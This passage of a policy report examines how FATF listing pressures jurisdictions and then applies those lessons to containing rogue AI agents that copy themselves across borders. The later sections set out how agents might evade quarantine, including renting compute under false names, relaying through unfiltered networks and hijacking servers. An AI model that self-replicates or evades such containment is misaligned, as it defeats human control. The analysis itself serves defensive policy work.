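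Of the four countries that left the grey list in October, Côte d'Ivoire had been on it for two years, Monaco for two years and four months, Bulgaria for three years and the Democratic Republic of the Congo for four.

Some of the countries still on the list are well behind schedule. Haiti, listed in June 2021, and Cameroon, listed in June 2023, have missed all their deadlines, though FATF acknowledges that both have made progress. Syria and Yemen have been on the list since 2010. They had completed most of their plans on paper by 2014, but war kept inspectors from visiting.

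### How banks turn a warning into a penalty

FATF can't fine a country or freeze its money. It doesn't ask for closer checks on dealings with grey-listed countries, and it discourages banks from cutting off whole groups of customers. If listing hurts a country, it is mostly because banks and investors act on it for their own reasons.

A bank in a small country usually needs an account with a large foreign bank, called a correspondent, to send and receive payments in dollars. The correspondent risks a heavy fine if it passes on criminal money, so it may respond to the country's blacklisting by asking the bank more questions, charging it more or closing its account.

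If a New York bank earns $60,000 a year from the account of a bank in a small listed country, and the extra checks cost $100,000, it will close the account. If a bank in a larger listed country brings in $2 million a year, the New York bank will pay for the checks and keep the account. The same listing can therefore cut off a small country while only inconveniencing a larger one.

Some governments strengthen the effect by law. According to the Basel Institute on Governance (2025), the EU and the UK use both of FATF's lists when they draw up their own lists of high-risk countries, for which banks must make closer checks. The US is less strict. National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) advises American banks that grey-listing doesn't by itself require closer checks on every customer connected with the country.

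Enforcement through markets avoids a common weakness of sanctions. A government that restricts trade with another country loses some trade itself, so it would rather leave sanctions to others. A bank that drops a risky customer is protecting its own profits, so nobody has to persuade it. But FATF can't set the size of the penalty, because banks decide for themselves how much business to cut.

Blacklisting can put pressure on a government through its own banks. According to a UCLA summary of *The Bankers' Blacklist*, a book by the political scientist Julia Morse, foreign banks lend less to listed countries, and local banks then press their governments for new laws.

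### Do listed countries reform, and do they lose money?

By October 2024 FATF had reviewed 137 countries and jurisdictions and publicly named 112 of them, according to *"Black and grey" lists*, a page from SAMIFIN, Madagascar's financial intelligence service. About three-quarters of those named (85) had made the required reforms and left the process. FATF regards this as proof that listing works. However, the figures don't show how many of the 85 would have reformed anyway, and FATF itself decides when a country has done enough.

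The count could also understate the effect. A government that reforms during its one-year grace period never appears on a list, so its reforms don't count as a success of listing. The 25 countries that FATF reviewed but didn't name may include some that reformed in time and others whose problems were never serious.

Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that listed countries criminalized terrorist financing to FATF's standard sooner than other countries did. Comparing timing is a better test than checking whether listed countries passed new laws, because many countries tightened their laws after the attacks of September 2001. She thinks markets were responsible, and that a list can change policy if investors trust the body that publishes it and the listed countries are competing for capital.

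The largest estimate of the financial penalty is that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Estimated separately, direct investment fell by 3.0% of GDP, purchases of shares and bonds by 2.9%, and other flows, such as bank loans, by 3.6%. These figures come from *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* by Kida and Paetzold (2021), two economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), who examined 89 emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017. Because a war or banking crisis can drive capital out of a country and may also make it more likely to be listed, they used machine learning to choose which of many economic and political factors to take into account.

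Payments between banks point to a smaller and more selective effect. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (Collin, Cook and Soramäki, 2016) draws on records from SWIFT, the network banks use to send payment instructions. Countries on the grey list received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad, but the number they sent didn't change. Payments from countries with weak controls of their own were more likely to fall, which is the opposite of what one might expect if cautious Western banks were driving the effect.

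In *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021) reran statistical models from earlier research and concluded that the results cast doubt on the market explanation. Their paper was an unfinished conference draft, but they note that earlier studies had raised the same doubt.

These findings can be reconciled, because a list can change laws without changing investment. Ministers may dislike seeing their country listed beside Syria and Yemen, or an important ally may press them to act. An action plan also gives officials specific tasks, which can help them overcome opponents at home. Even an unfounded fear of losing investment could be enough if nobody checks it. The evidence that listing speeds up legal change therefore seems stronger than the evidence that lost capital is the cause.

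The IMF estimate still gives a rough idea of how large the penalty could be. For an economy of $20 billion, 7.6% of GDP is about $1.5 billion of missing capital a year. The country would lose less income than that, because foreign investors would have taken most of the profit. If each missing dollar would have added five cents to the country's yearly income, the loss in the first year would be $76 million.

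In the earlier example, that loss is more than the $50 million in fees that each of ten lax countries earns, but far less than the $500 million that the only lax country left would earn. If the missing capital kept building up at the same rate, the loss would pass $500 million in the seventh year. A government that expected to stay on the list that long would have reason to reform, but a minister who expected to leave office in three years might not.

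### Passing laws without enforcing them

A government can pass a law to satisfy inspectors and then fail to use it. Countries have become better at passing anti-money-laundering laws. In a 2022 review, FATF found that 76% of countries had satisfactorily put its 40 recommendations in place, up from 36% in 2012. The results in practice are much worse, especially in poor countries. FATF's president, Giles Thomson, said at a press conference in October 2026 that 84% of the assessed outcomes in the world's least developed countries had received the lowest rating for effectiveness (Tribune, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*).

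FATF replies that it now looks at how countries apply their laws as well as at the laws themselves. To leave the grey list, Angola, Bolivia, Kenya and Nepal must investigate and prosecute more money laundering, and Kuwait must make sure its register of company owners is accurate. This is an improvement, although a government could meet some of the targets by prosecuting a few minor offenders. The early smallpox programmes had a similar problem when they measured progress by vaccinations instead of cases.

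### Harm to poor countries

Listing can hurt people who have nothing to do with laundering. Migrants' transfers to their families, like most cross-border payments, pass through correspondent accounts, so a bank that closes an account to avoid risk also stops harmless payments. Poor countries are especially exposed because their banks bring correspondents little income. They are also exposed because a government with few trained investigators will find it hard to complete a long action plan, so listing may punish it for a lack of capacity.

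FATF partly accepts this criticism. FATF (2024) changed its rules to prioritize its own members, high-income countries, and countries with more than $10 billion in their financial sectors. It will review a least developed country only if it agrees that the country poses a significant risk, and it can give that country two years to improve instead of one. FATF expected these changes to halve the number of low-capacity countries on its lists in the next round. It also tells governments not to disrupt humanitarian aid or remittances. In October 2026 it agreed to introduce evaluations tailored to low-capacity countries, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026).

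These changes seem fair, but they conflict with the idea that global safeguards are only as strong as the weakest country's. If launderers look for the laxest country, they could move to those that FATF has decided not to pursue. FATF implicitly assumes that a very small financial sector can't handle much criminal money without attracting attention. Nauru's paper banks handled sums far larger than its economy, which casts doubt on that assumption.

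### Powerful countries

FATF has never put the US on either list. Its 2016 evaluation gave the US the lowest rating for its rules on identifying the real owners of companies, which launderers often use to hide money. Congress passed a law in 2021 that required most companies to report their owners, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from it.

The US stayed below the thresholds for a review, but only narrowly. It fell clearly short on two of the six essential recommendations, and falling short on a third would have triggered a review. The thresholds are also based on the number of failings, regardless of how much money is involved, so one gap in the world's largest financial system could matter more than 20 in a small one.

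FATF's consensus rule also makes it hard to list a state with powerful allies. FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023, a year after the invasion of Ukraine. Ukraine has repeatedly called for FATF to blacklist Russia, but Russia is on neither the black list nor the grey list.

Wealth doesn't fully protect a country from being listed, though. Monaco and Kuwait have been on the grey list in the past two years, and Malta and the United Arab Emirates were on it earlier. The 2024 criteria should bring more rich countries under review. FATF adopted a new evaluation of the US in October 2026 and plans to publish it in December.

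### The effect on laundering itself

The most serious objection is that all this activity may not reduce laundering. *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime, 2026), which reports the findings of a conference of officials, banks and researchers, puts compliance spending at hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Recorded confiscations remain small, and nobody measures how much crime the rules prevent. In *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?*, Ronald Pol (2020) estimated that the authorities intercept less than 0.1% of criminal finances and that compliance costs more than 100 times the amount they recover.

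The amount confiscated is an incomplete measure of whether anti-laundering rules work, because the rules can also deter crime or make laundering more expensive. If launderers once paid 5% of their money in fees and now pay 15%, crime has become less profitable even if the police seize nothing. But nobody has reliable data on how these fees have changed over time, and estimates of the total amount laundered are too rough to show a trend.

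Speed is another difficulty. According to Thomson, criminals in Thailand could move stolen money from a victim's account out of the financial system in three to five minutes, while victims took an average of 20 hours to realise what had happened. Evaluations every few years and deadlines of two or three years can make a country write better rules, but they don't by themselves enable its banks to stop a payment within minutes.

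### Why North Korea and Iran stay on the black list

FATF first called for countermeasures against Iran in 2009 and against North Korea in 2011. Neither state has met FATF's demands.

One is that they have already largely lost the access to foreign banks that blacklisting puts at risk. The US and others had imposed sanctions on both for their nuclear programmes, and most large banks won't deal with either. Suppose that full access to foreign banks would be worth $20 billion a year to a country, but sanctions block 90% of it whatever FATF decides. Leaving the black list would then be worth at most $2 billion a year, so blacklisting adds the least pressure on the states already under the heaviest sanctions.

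Iran's record fits this explanation fairly well. It made a high-level commitment to FATF in June 2016, soon after the nuclear agreement had lifted many sanctions, and FATF suspended its countermeasures. Iran's action plan expired in January 2018 with much of it unfinished, and the US left the nuclear agreement that May. FATF restored full countermeasures in February 2020. Iran seems to have made more effort when it could expect real access to foreign banks in return.

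Compliance would also require Iran to give up a policy it values. Iran's ban on terrorist financing exempts groups "attempting to end foreign occupation, colonialism and racism". FATF wants Iran to remove this exemption, which Iran uses to justify its support for armed groups such as Hezbollah. Iran has since ratified two UN conventions, on organised crime and on terrorist financing, but with reservations that FATF considers too broad. In September 2026 Iran reported a new framework for receiving foreign requests to freeze assets. FATF called this limited progress and kept Iran on the blacklist.

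North Korea has even less reason to comply, because its government is a major launderer. The FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. Effective controls would stop the government from using money it stole.

Another weakness of exclusion is that it depends on every country taking part. North Korea needs only a few willing banks, and FATF warns that it uses front companies, shell companies and joint ventures to hide its part in transactions. FATF reports that North Korea has become more connected to the international financial system in recent years, despite the calls for countermeasures. Outsiders have also known less about its methods since the UN panel that monitored the sanctions closed in 2024, after Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate. Exclusion is therefore itself a weakest-link good, and how well it works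 may depend on the least strict country.

### Indifferent states and hostile ones

FATF doesn't record why governments fail to act, so outsiders have to infer their motives from what they do. Monaco and Bulgaria had working administrations and banks that depended on foreign business, and they finished their reform plans about two to three years after FATF listed them. We would expect this of a state that had been able to reform but indifferent, because listing made ignoring the problem worse for it than dealing with it. The process is still slow. Including a year of grace before the listing, Monaco's case would have taken more than three years.

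Listing does much less for a state that can't act. Haiti's government has been trying to carry out its plan while armed gangs control much of the capital, and further pressure won't provide trained investigators or protection for judges. The Democratic Republic of the Congo took four years to complete its plan, which included basic tasks such as giving its financial intelligence unit enough resources.

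Myanmar is closer to a state that profits. Criminals there run compounds where workers, many of them trafficked, defraud people around the world online, and armed groups allied with the army have taken a share of the money. Myanmar agreed to an action plan in February 2020 and let it expire in September 2021, after the army had seized power. FATF moved it to the black list in October 2022. In June 2026, FATF warned that it would consider countermeasures if Myanmar made no further progress by October. In October, it moved the deadline to February 2027. Myanmar has investigated more international cases and confiscated more criminal property, so the extra time may be a reasonable reward. But its government may not take the new deadline very seriously, since the last one passed without consequences.

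More than 15 years of pressure on North Korea and Iran haven't produced the reforms that FATF wants. Countermeasures are still useful even if the two governments never change, because they make it harder to move money through other countries' banks. But other countries have to maintain this quarantine for as long as the hostility lasts, and North Korea's growing financial links suggest that some aren't.

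## Could exclusion work against a state that shelters AI agents?

Other states might cut a haven off from trade, finance, computing or networks to pressure its government, by making it too expensive to keep sheltering the agents. Exclusion can also act as a quarantine, making it harder for agents to leave even if the government never yields. FATF's record suggests that pressure can move indifferent governments with foreign business to lose, but not hostile ones, so quarantine matters most where pressure fails.

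### Pressure and quarantine

The profiting state in the earlier example would lose $170 million a year by removing its agents. If a ban on its fish exports cost it $200 million a year, that would be enough to change its decision, although the ban wouldn't stop any copies from leaving. A filter on its internet traffic might cost the government nothing but keep most copies from leaving.

The two purposes can conflict. A government gives in to pressure only if it expects relief in return, while a quarantine has to stay until inspectors are confident the copies are gone, which may take months. Other states could avoid this conflict by using a separate measure for each purpose, lifting the fish ban as soon as the government let inspectors in and the filter only after the inspectors had stopped finding copies. Isolation can also slow removal, because the haven's technicians need patches and advice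 from abroad.

A quarantine can also have weak links, which are the networks that don't enforce it. In the earlier haven example, 50 copies leave each day. Suppose they leave in equal numbers through ten neighbouring networks, and nine of those networks begin blocking 90% of them. If the agents keep to their old routes, 9.5 copies a day get out and the number abroad falls from 400 to 76. If they all switch to the tenth network, the number abroad stays at 400. A country can instead filter traffic at its own border, but agents may still reach it through an infected machine elsewhere.

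### What other states could cut off

| Lever | Who controls it | Effect on the agents | Ways around it | Who else suffers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Mainly the US government and chip companies | Limits the haven's future hardware | Smuggling, stockpiling | Universities and firms that need chips |
| Cloud services | A few large companies, mostly American | Stops copies renting machines abroad | False names, resellers, stolen accounts | Businesses that depend on foreign cloud services |
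| Payments | Banks and their governments | Makes it harder to earn money and pay rent | Cryptocurrency, front companies | Importers, migrants' families |
| Network routes | Backbone companies, cable owners, neighbouring states | Hinders copying and remote attacks | Relays in other countries, satellites | Almost everyone in the haven |

A chip embargo would leave the haven with the chips it already had, so it would not immediately reduce the number of copies of an agent the haven could run. It would matter more over several years, as old chips failed, but very little if capable agents could run on household devices. Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to tracking chips through manufacturers and distributors, but they say that location checks built into chips and the monitoring of consumer hardware lack even working prototypes. They want international tracking to begin soon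 because it will get harder with time.

In November 2026 the US extended its chip controls from shipments to rented computing. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to certain foreign companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent company in Macau or a country on a US restricted list. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the list includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and that the threshold equals about 750 H100s.

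That threshold may suit the rule's purpose of keeping Chinese companies from renting large amounts of American computing power, but it would do little against rogue agents. A data centre could provide 750 H100s without a licence, enough to run 750 copies of a model that fits on one GPU. In the earlier example, 171 copies were enough to create 50 new ones abroad each day. An agent that rented under a false name also wouldn't look like a Chinese or Iranian company.

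The rule's customer checks may be more useful. Exporters are expected to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, and must treat a failure to provide enough information as a warning sign. These records could help investigators trace accounts an agent has rented. The legal basis is unsettled, however. The law firm WilmerHale explains in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that the US Commerce Department had previously advised that its export rules didn't cover providing computing power.

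The rule was a response to evasion. Chinese companies that couldn't buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips had rented time on them in Southeast Asia, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). When Chinese AI companies heard that a rule was coming, they tried to reserve capacity abroad first. A haven could stock up in the same way if other states announced an embargo long before imposing it.

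Cutting off payments would mostly affect agents that rent their hardware. It would also reduce what a state could earn from hosting agents, provided the customers or the money came from abroad.

Blocking network routes is the only one of these measures that could directly stop attacks from machines inside the haven. Disconnecting the country completely would be a smaller version of the global internet shutdown that Vermeer considered, and would do similar harm within its borders. Network operators could instead block only the addresses that copies were spreading from. Blocking large file transfers would achieve less, because agents that use open models don't need to send the weights across the border.

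### When a threat is credible

Suppose the profiting state has ten trading partners, and trade with each is worth $30 million a year to each side. If five partners stop trading, the state loses $150 million a year, less than the $170 million it would lose by removing the agents, so it keeps them. If six stop, it loses $180 million and removes them. But if the other four take over half of the lost trade, the state loses only $90 million and keeps the agents.

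The partners must also be willing to carry out the threat. If the state refuses anyway, each partner that stopped trading loses $30 million a year for nothing and has a reason to start again. A government that expects this can keep refusing until trade resumes.

Measures that also work as a quarantine make more credible threats. If a ban on trading computing services with the haven protected a partner from $50 million of damage a year, that partner would be $20 million better off keeping the ban, even if the haven never gave in. The haven would then have no reason to expect the partner to lift it. A ban on the haven's fish exports lacks this advantage because fish exports don't carry agents.

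### Linking trade to a public good

Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, studied how many countries must take part before exclusion works. Cooperation on trade is relatively easy because a country can answer a partner's tariff with one of its own. But a country that stops contributing to a global public good harms all the others a little, and none of them can easily punish it alone. Making trade depend on contributions might therefore help supply the good.

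In their game, N identical countries each decide whether to join an agreement. Members contribute to the good, trade freely with one another and impose tariffs on outsiders. Outsiders contribute nothing and impose tariffs on members in return. Let g be what a country gains by not contributing, and t what it loses when it and one partner put tariffs on each other. If k other countries have joined, a country does better by joining when

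t × k − t × (N − 1 − k) > g

Joining saves the country a tariff war with each of the k members but starts one with each of the outsiders. Rearranging gives the tipping point:

k > (N − 1)/2 + g/(2t)

The tipping point is always more than half of the other countries, so a country that thinks each of the others is as likely to join as not will find it safer to stay out. If g is greater than t × (N − 1), free riding is worth more than all the country's trade gains, so the country stays out even when every other country has joined.

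The economist William Nordhaus got a more hopeful result for a "climate club" that would put tariffs on non-members, but he assumed that all countries would agree beforehand not to retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg don't think such a promise is credible, since a country facing a tariff does better by imposing one too.

600 students in Germany then played the game in groups of five. With g = 3, the tipping point is three other members if t = 3, and four if t = 1. In the version with the larger trade gains, a student who contributed when everybody else did earned 22 tokens a round. A student who was the only one to refuse earned 25 tokens if trade was separate from the public good, but only 13 if the two were linked.

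Each group played five rounds without the link, and then voted four times on whether to adopt it, playing five rounds after each vote. In some groups a single vote was enough to link trade to the good for everyone, and all the students remained free to contribute or not. In others, adopting the link took three or four votes, depending on the tipping point, and those who voted for it had to contribute. The percentages below show how many groups adopted the link, and how often students in those groups contributed:

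| Trade gains and voting rule | Adopted at first vote | Contributed | Adopted at last vote | Contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, one vote enough | 80% | 85% | 80% | 94% |
| Large, majority with commitment | 50% | 98% | 95% | 99% |
| Small, one vote enough | 100% | 58% | 75% | 72% |
| Small, majority with commitment | 40% | 100% | 75% | 100% |

Groups that required only one vote tried the link sooner but often failed to make it work, especially when the trade gains were small. In 15 of 18 failures, the group either kept failing or gave up on the link. Groups that needed a majority committed to contributing started more slowly but almost always succeeded once they adopted the link. In another version, with a majority vote but no duty to contribute, groups did no better than when one vote was enough.

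Real states differ in size and in how much they trade, so the tipping points don't apply to a containment treaty, but the design might. A treaty could delay exclusion until enough states had signed, so that the first signatories wouldn't bear the burden alone. The Montreal Protocol similarly combined trade restrictions with a minimum number of members. But the committed groups started slowly, which would be a serious drawback during an outbreak, so states would need to sign before one began.

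### Certifying jurisdictions

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify states whose oversight of civilian AI met international standards, rather than certifying individual companies or AI projects. Certified states could ban imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified states, and stop exporting specialised hardware to them. The proposal borrows from FATF and from the UN organisations for aviation and shipping.

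Trager and colleagues suggest making the import and export restrictions a condition of certification, which would help get enough states to take part. A state that kept selling chips to an uncertified haven would risk losing its own certificate, so it would have a reason to enforce the restrictions even if it cared little about the haven.

For containment, though, inspectors would need to test how quickly a state finds and removes rogue copies before certifying it. Oversight of AI developers is of little use in a state that has no developers but many computers running rogue copies. The import ban would also put little pressure on a small haven that exports mostly fish or minerals, unless certified states blocked goods from any exporter that used AI.

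Unlike FATF, which lists the states with the worst problems, a certification scheme treats every state as unqualified until it passes. If 40 states passed in the first year, the other 153 members of the United Nations would face restrictions, most of them for lack of staff or time. They would be more likely to trade with one another and less likely to help isolate an actual haven. A long introductory period, with help for poor states, would reduce this danger.

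Researchers still cite the proposal, as in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty ideas, but the politics look unfavourable. Chatham House, a British policy institute, argued before the September 2026 summit between the US and China that enforceable agreements were untenable for both. In its view, the US has no incentive to let a treaty constrain its AI industry, and China can't accept outside access to confidential model weights and training methods. China's objection applies less to containment, because inspectors looking for copies of a known rogue agent wouldn't need a company's weights, though they would still need access to servers that hold other secrets.

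Cooperation on more modest measures may be easier than exclusion. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that governments are converging on a short list of extreme risks and on practical measures such as reporting serious incidents within about 72 hours. It concedes that loss of control is the most disputed risk on the list, and 72 hours is a long time to wait for a report when agents can copy themselves.

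### What would justify listing a state

Finding rogue agents in a country can't be enough to show that the state shelters them, because they may run there without the government's knowledge. If it were enough, the US, which has most of the world's AI hardware, might be among the first states counted as a shelter. An attack from an IP address in the country is even weaker evidence. The agents may only be passing traffic through a hijacked machine there, and a rival could plant copies to get the country into trouble.

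How a government responds to reports is better evidence. Suppose governments that try to remove reported copies leave 30% of them running past an agreed deadline, and governments that don't try leave 90%. If other states report ten copies to each government and list any country that leaves eight or more running, they will list about 93% of the governments that aren't trying and only 0.2% of the governments that are. If someone plants copies in a country to frame its government, the government can clear itself by removing them.

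However, a state that lacks trained staff might also leave 90% of the copies running. The test doesn't show why a state failed to act, so an offer of help should come before any listing.

Pressure and quarantine also require different standards of proof. Before pressuring a government, other states should have evidence that it could have acted and chose not to, which may take weeks or months to collect. A network can block an address with evidence only that copies are spreading from it. Blocking can start within hours, and a mistake does less harm because the block can end as soon as the machine is clean.

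The US chip rule shows how a government can list countries for the risk they pose without judging their motives. It requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because US officials think too many chips are diverted through these countries. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), the Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The Vanguard USA reports that the Commerce Department has also said it could restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, which would put pressure on their governments.

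This is much faster than FATF's consensus process, but when one government controls the list, other countries may see it as a tool of that government's foreign policy. The chip rule also exempts US-headquartered companies that meet reporting requirements. A similar exemption in a containment regime would leave a gap, since agents can hijack an American company's servers in Malaysia as easily as a Malaysian company's.

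### The US and China in late 2026

Serious exclusion of a haven would need both the US and China, because the haven could otherwise turn to whichever stayed out. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced a dialogue on AI, which Trump prefers to call "super intelligence", and a separate channel for communicating about incidents. It did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what the two sides would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

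In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo suggests that one likely reason for the two countries to use the planned channel would be an autonomous agent getting into websites or other internet resources without permission. He points out that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on when to tell each other.

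A warning from abroad could help a state notice a copy sooner. In the earlier example of an unprepared state, noticing took 3 of the 10 days before removal, and R was 1.25. If the channel cut those 3 days to 1, R would fall to 1.0 and the number of copies would hold steady. That would be a large gain, and the channel would need only a telephone line and a small staff. But it wouldn't oblige either government to remove any copies.

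Progress since September has been limited. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue now existed and that the two countries were setting up a direct channel for prompt warnings, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that officials had still not settled the details when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. At the meeting, Xi called for closer coordination on AI risks, while Trump said the US opposed any "globalist regulation" of the technology.

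The newest understanding concerns weapons. Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. The agreement doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. It also doesn't directly apply to agents that neither army controls.

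The US chip rule took effect in the same week. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and warned of countermeasures, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Barrett and Dannenberg would expect such retaliation. The rule also makes it harder to use exclusion for containment. Because the US already restricts chips to stay ahead of China, Chinese officials have reason to suspect that a new restriction has the same purpose, even if it is really aimed at rogue agents.

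### A major power as the haven

The threat of exclusion would be least credible against the US or China. Suppose cutting off a major power would cost other states $200 billion a year, while the agents it shelters do $10 billion of damage abroad. Even if exclusion stopped all the damage, the other states would lose a net $190 billion a year, so the major power could safely ignore the threat.

The US also controls most of the tools for excluding a state. A coalition that tried to deny it chips and cloud services would cut itself off from nearly three-quarters of the world's AI computing capacity. China is more vulnerable to exclusion, but it makes chips of its own and can retaliate. InfoCom notes that American officials already worry about shortages of rare earths and other critical minerals from China.

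On the other hand, a major power has more computers to protect than a small haven, so it has more reason to remove the agents for its own sake. The more likely problem is partial shelter, in which an intelligence agency or a favoured company keeps some agents running while the government removes the rest. Other countries could then do little except improve their own defences and report the copies they find.

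Between the US and China, reporting might work better than exclusion. Each power could promise to remove the copies that the other reports, which would have the same structure as a trade agreement. If China ignored American reports, the US could ignore Chinese ones, and each would suffer from the other's agents. The incident channel could therefore be used for more than warnings, although neither government has announced such a promise.

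### A haven already under sanctions

North Korea and Iran pose the opposite problem, because other states have little left to withhold from them. Both were already on the US restricted list for chips, so the November rule mainly closes off computing power that their companies might have rented elsewhere. A state with few legal sources of foreign money may also place more value on hosting fees of $120 million a year.

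Relief from existing sanctions could be a stronger incentive than new sanctions. But it would be a side payment, with the difficulties of the Agreed Framework, and it would weaken sanctions imposed for other reasons, such as nuclear weapons. The governments that imposed them would have to decide whether removing the agents justified that. A narrow exemption would weaken the sanctions less. Governments could allow the sale of equipment and software for finding rogue agents, which existing export controls might otherwise block, and let foreign technicians accept payment for the work.

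If the state still refused, the remaining option would be to quarantine it. Existing sanctions might make this somewhat easier, since a country with little advanced hardware can run fewer copies of the agents, and one with few foreign connections has fewer routes to filter. But the networks and banks that still deal with such a state are often in countries that don't support the sanctions. Their governments would have to help, and the risk the agents pose to their own countries may persuade them more than another appeal to enforce sanctions they dislike.
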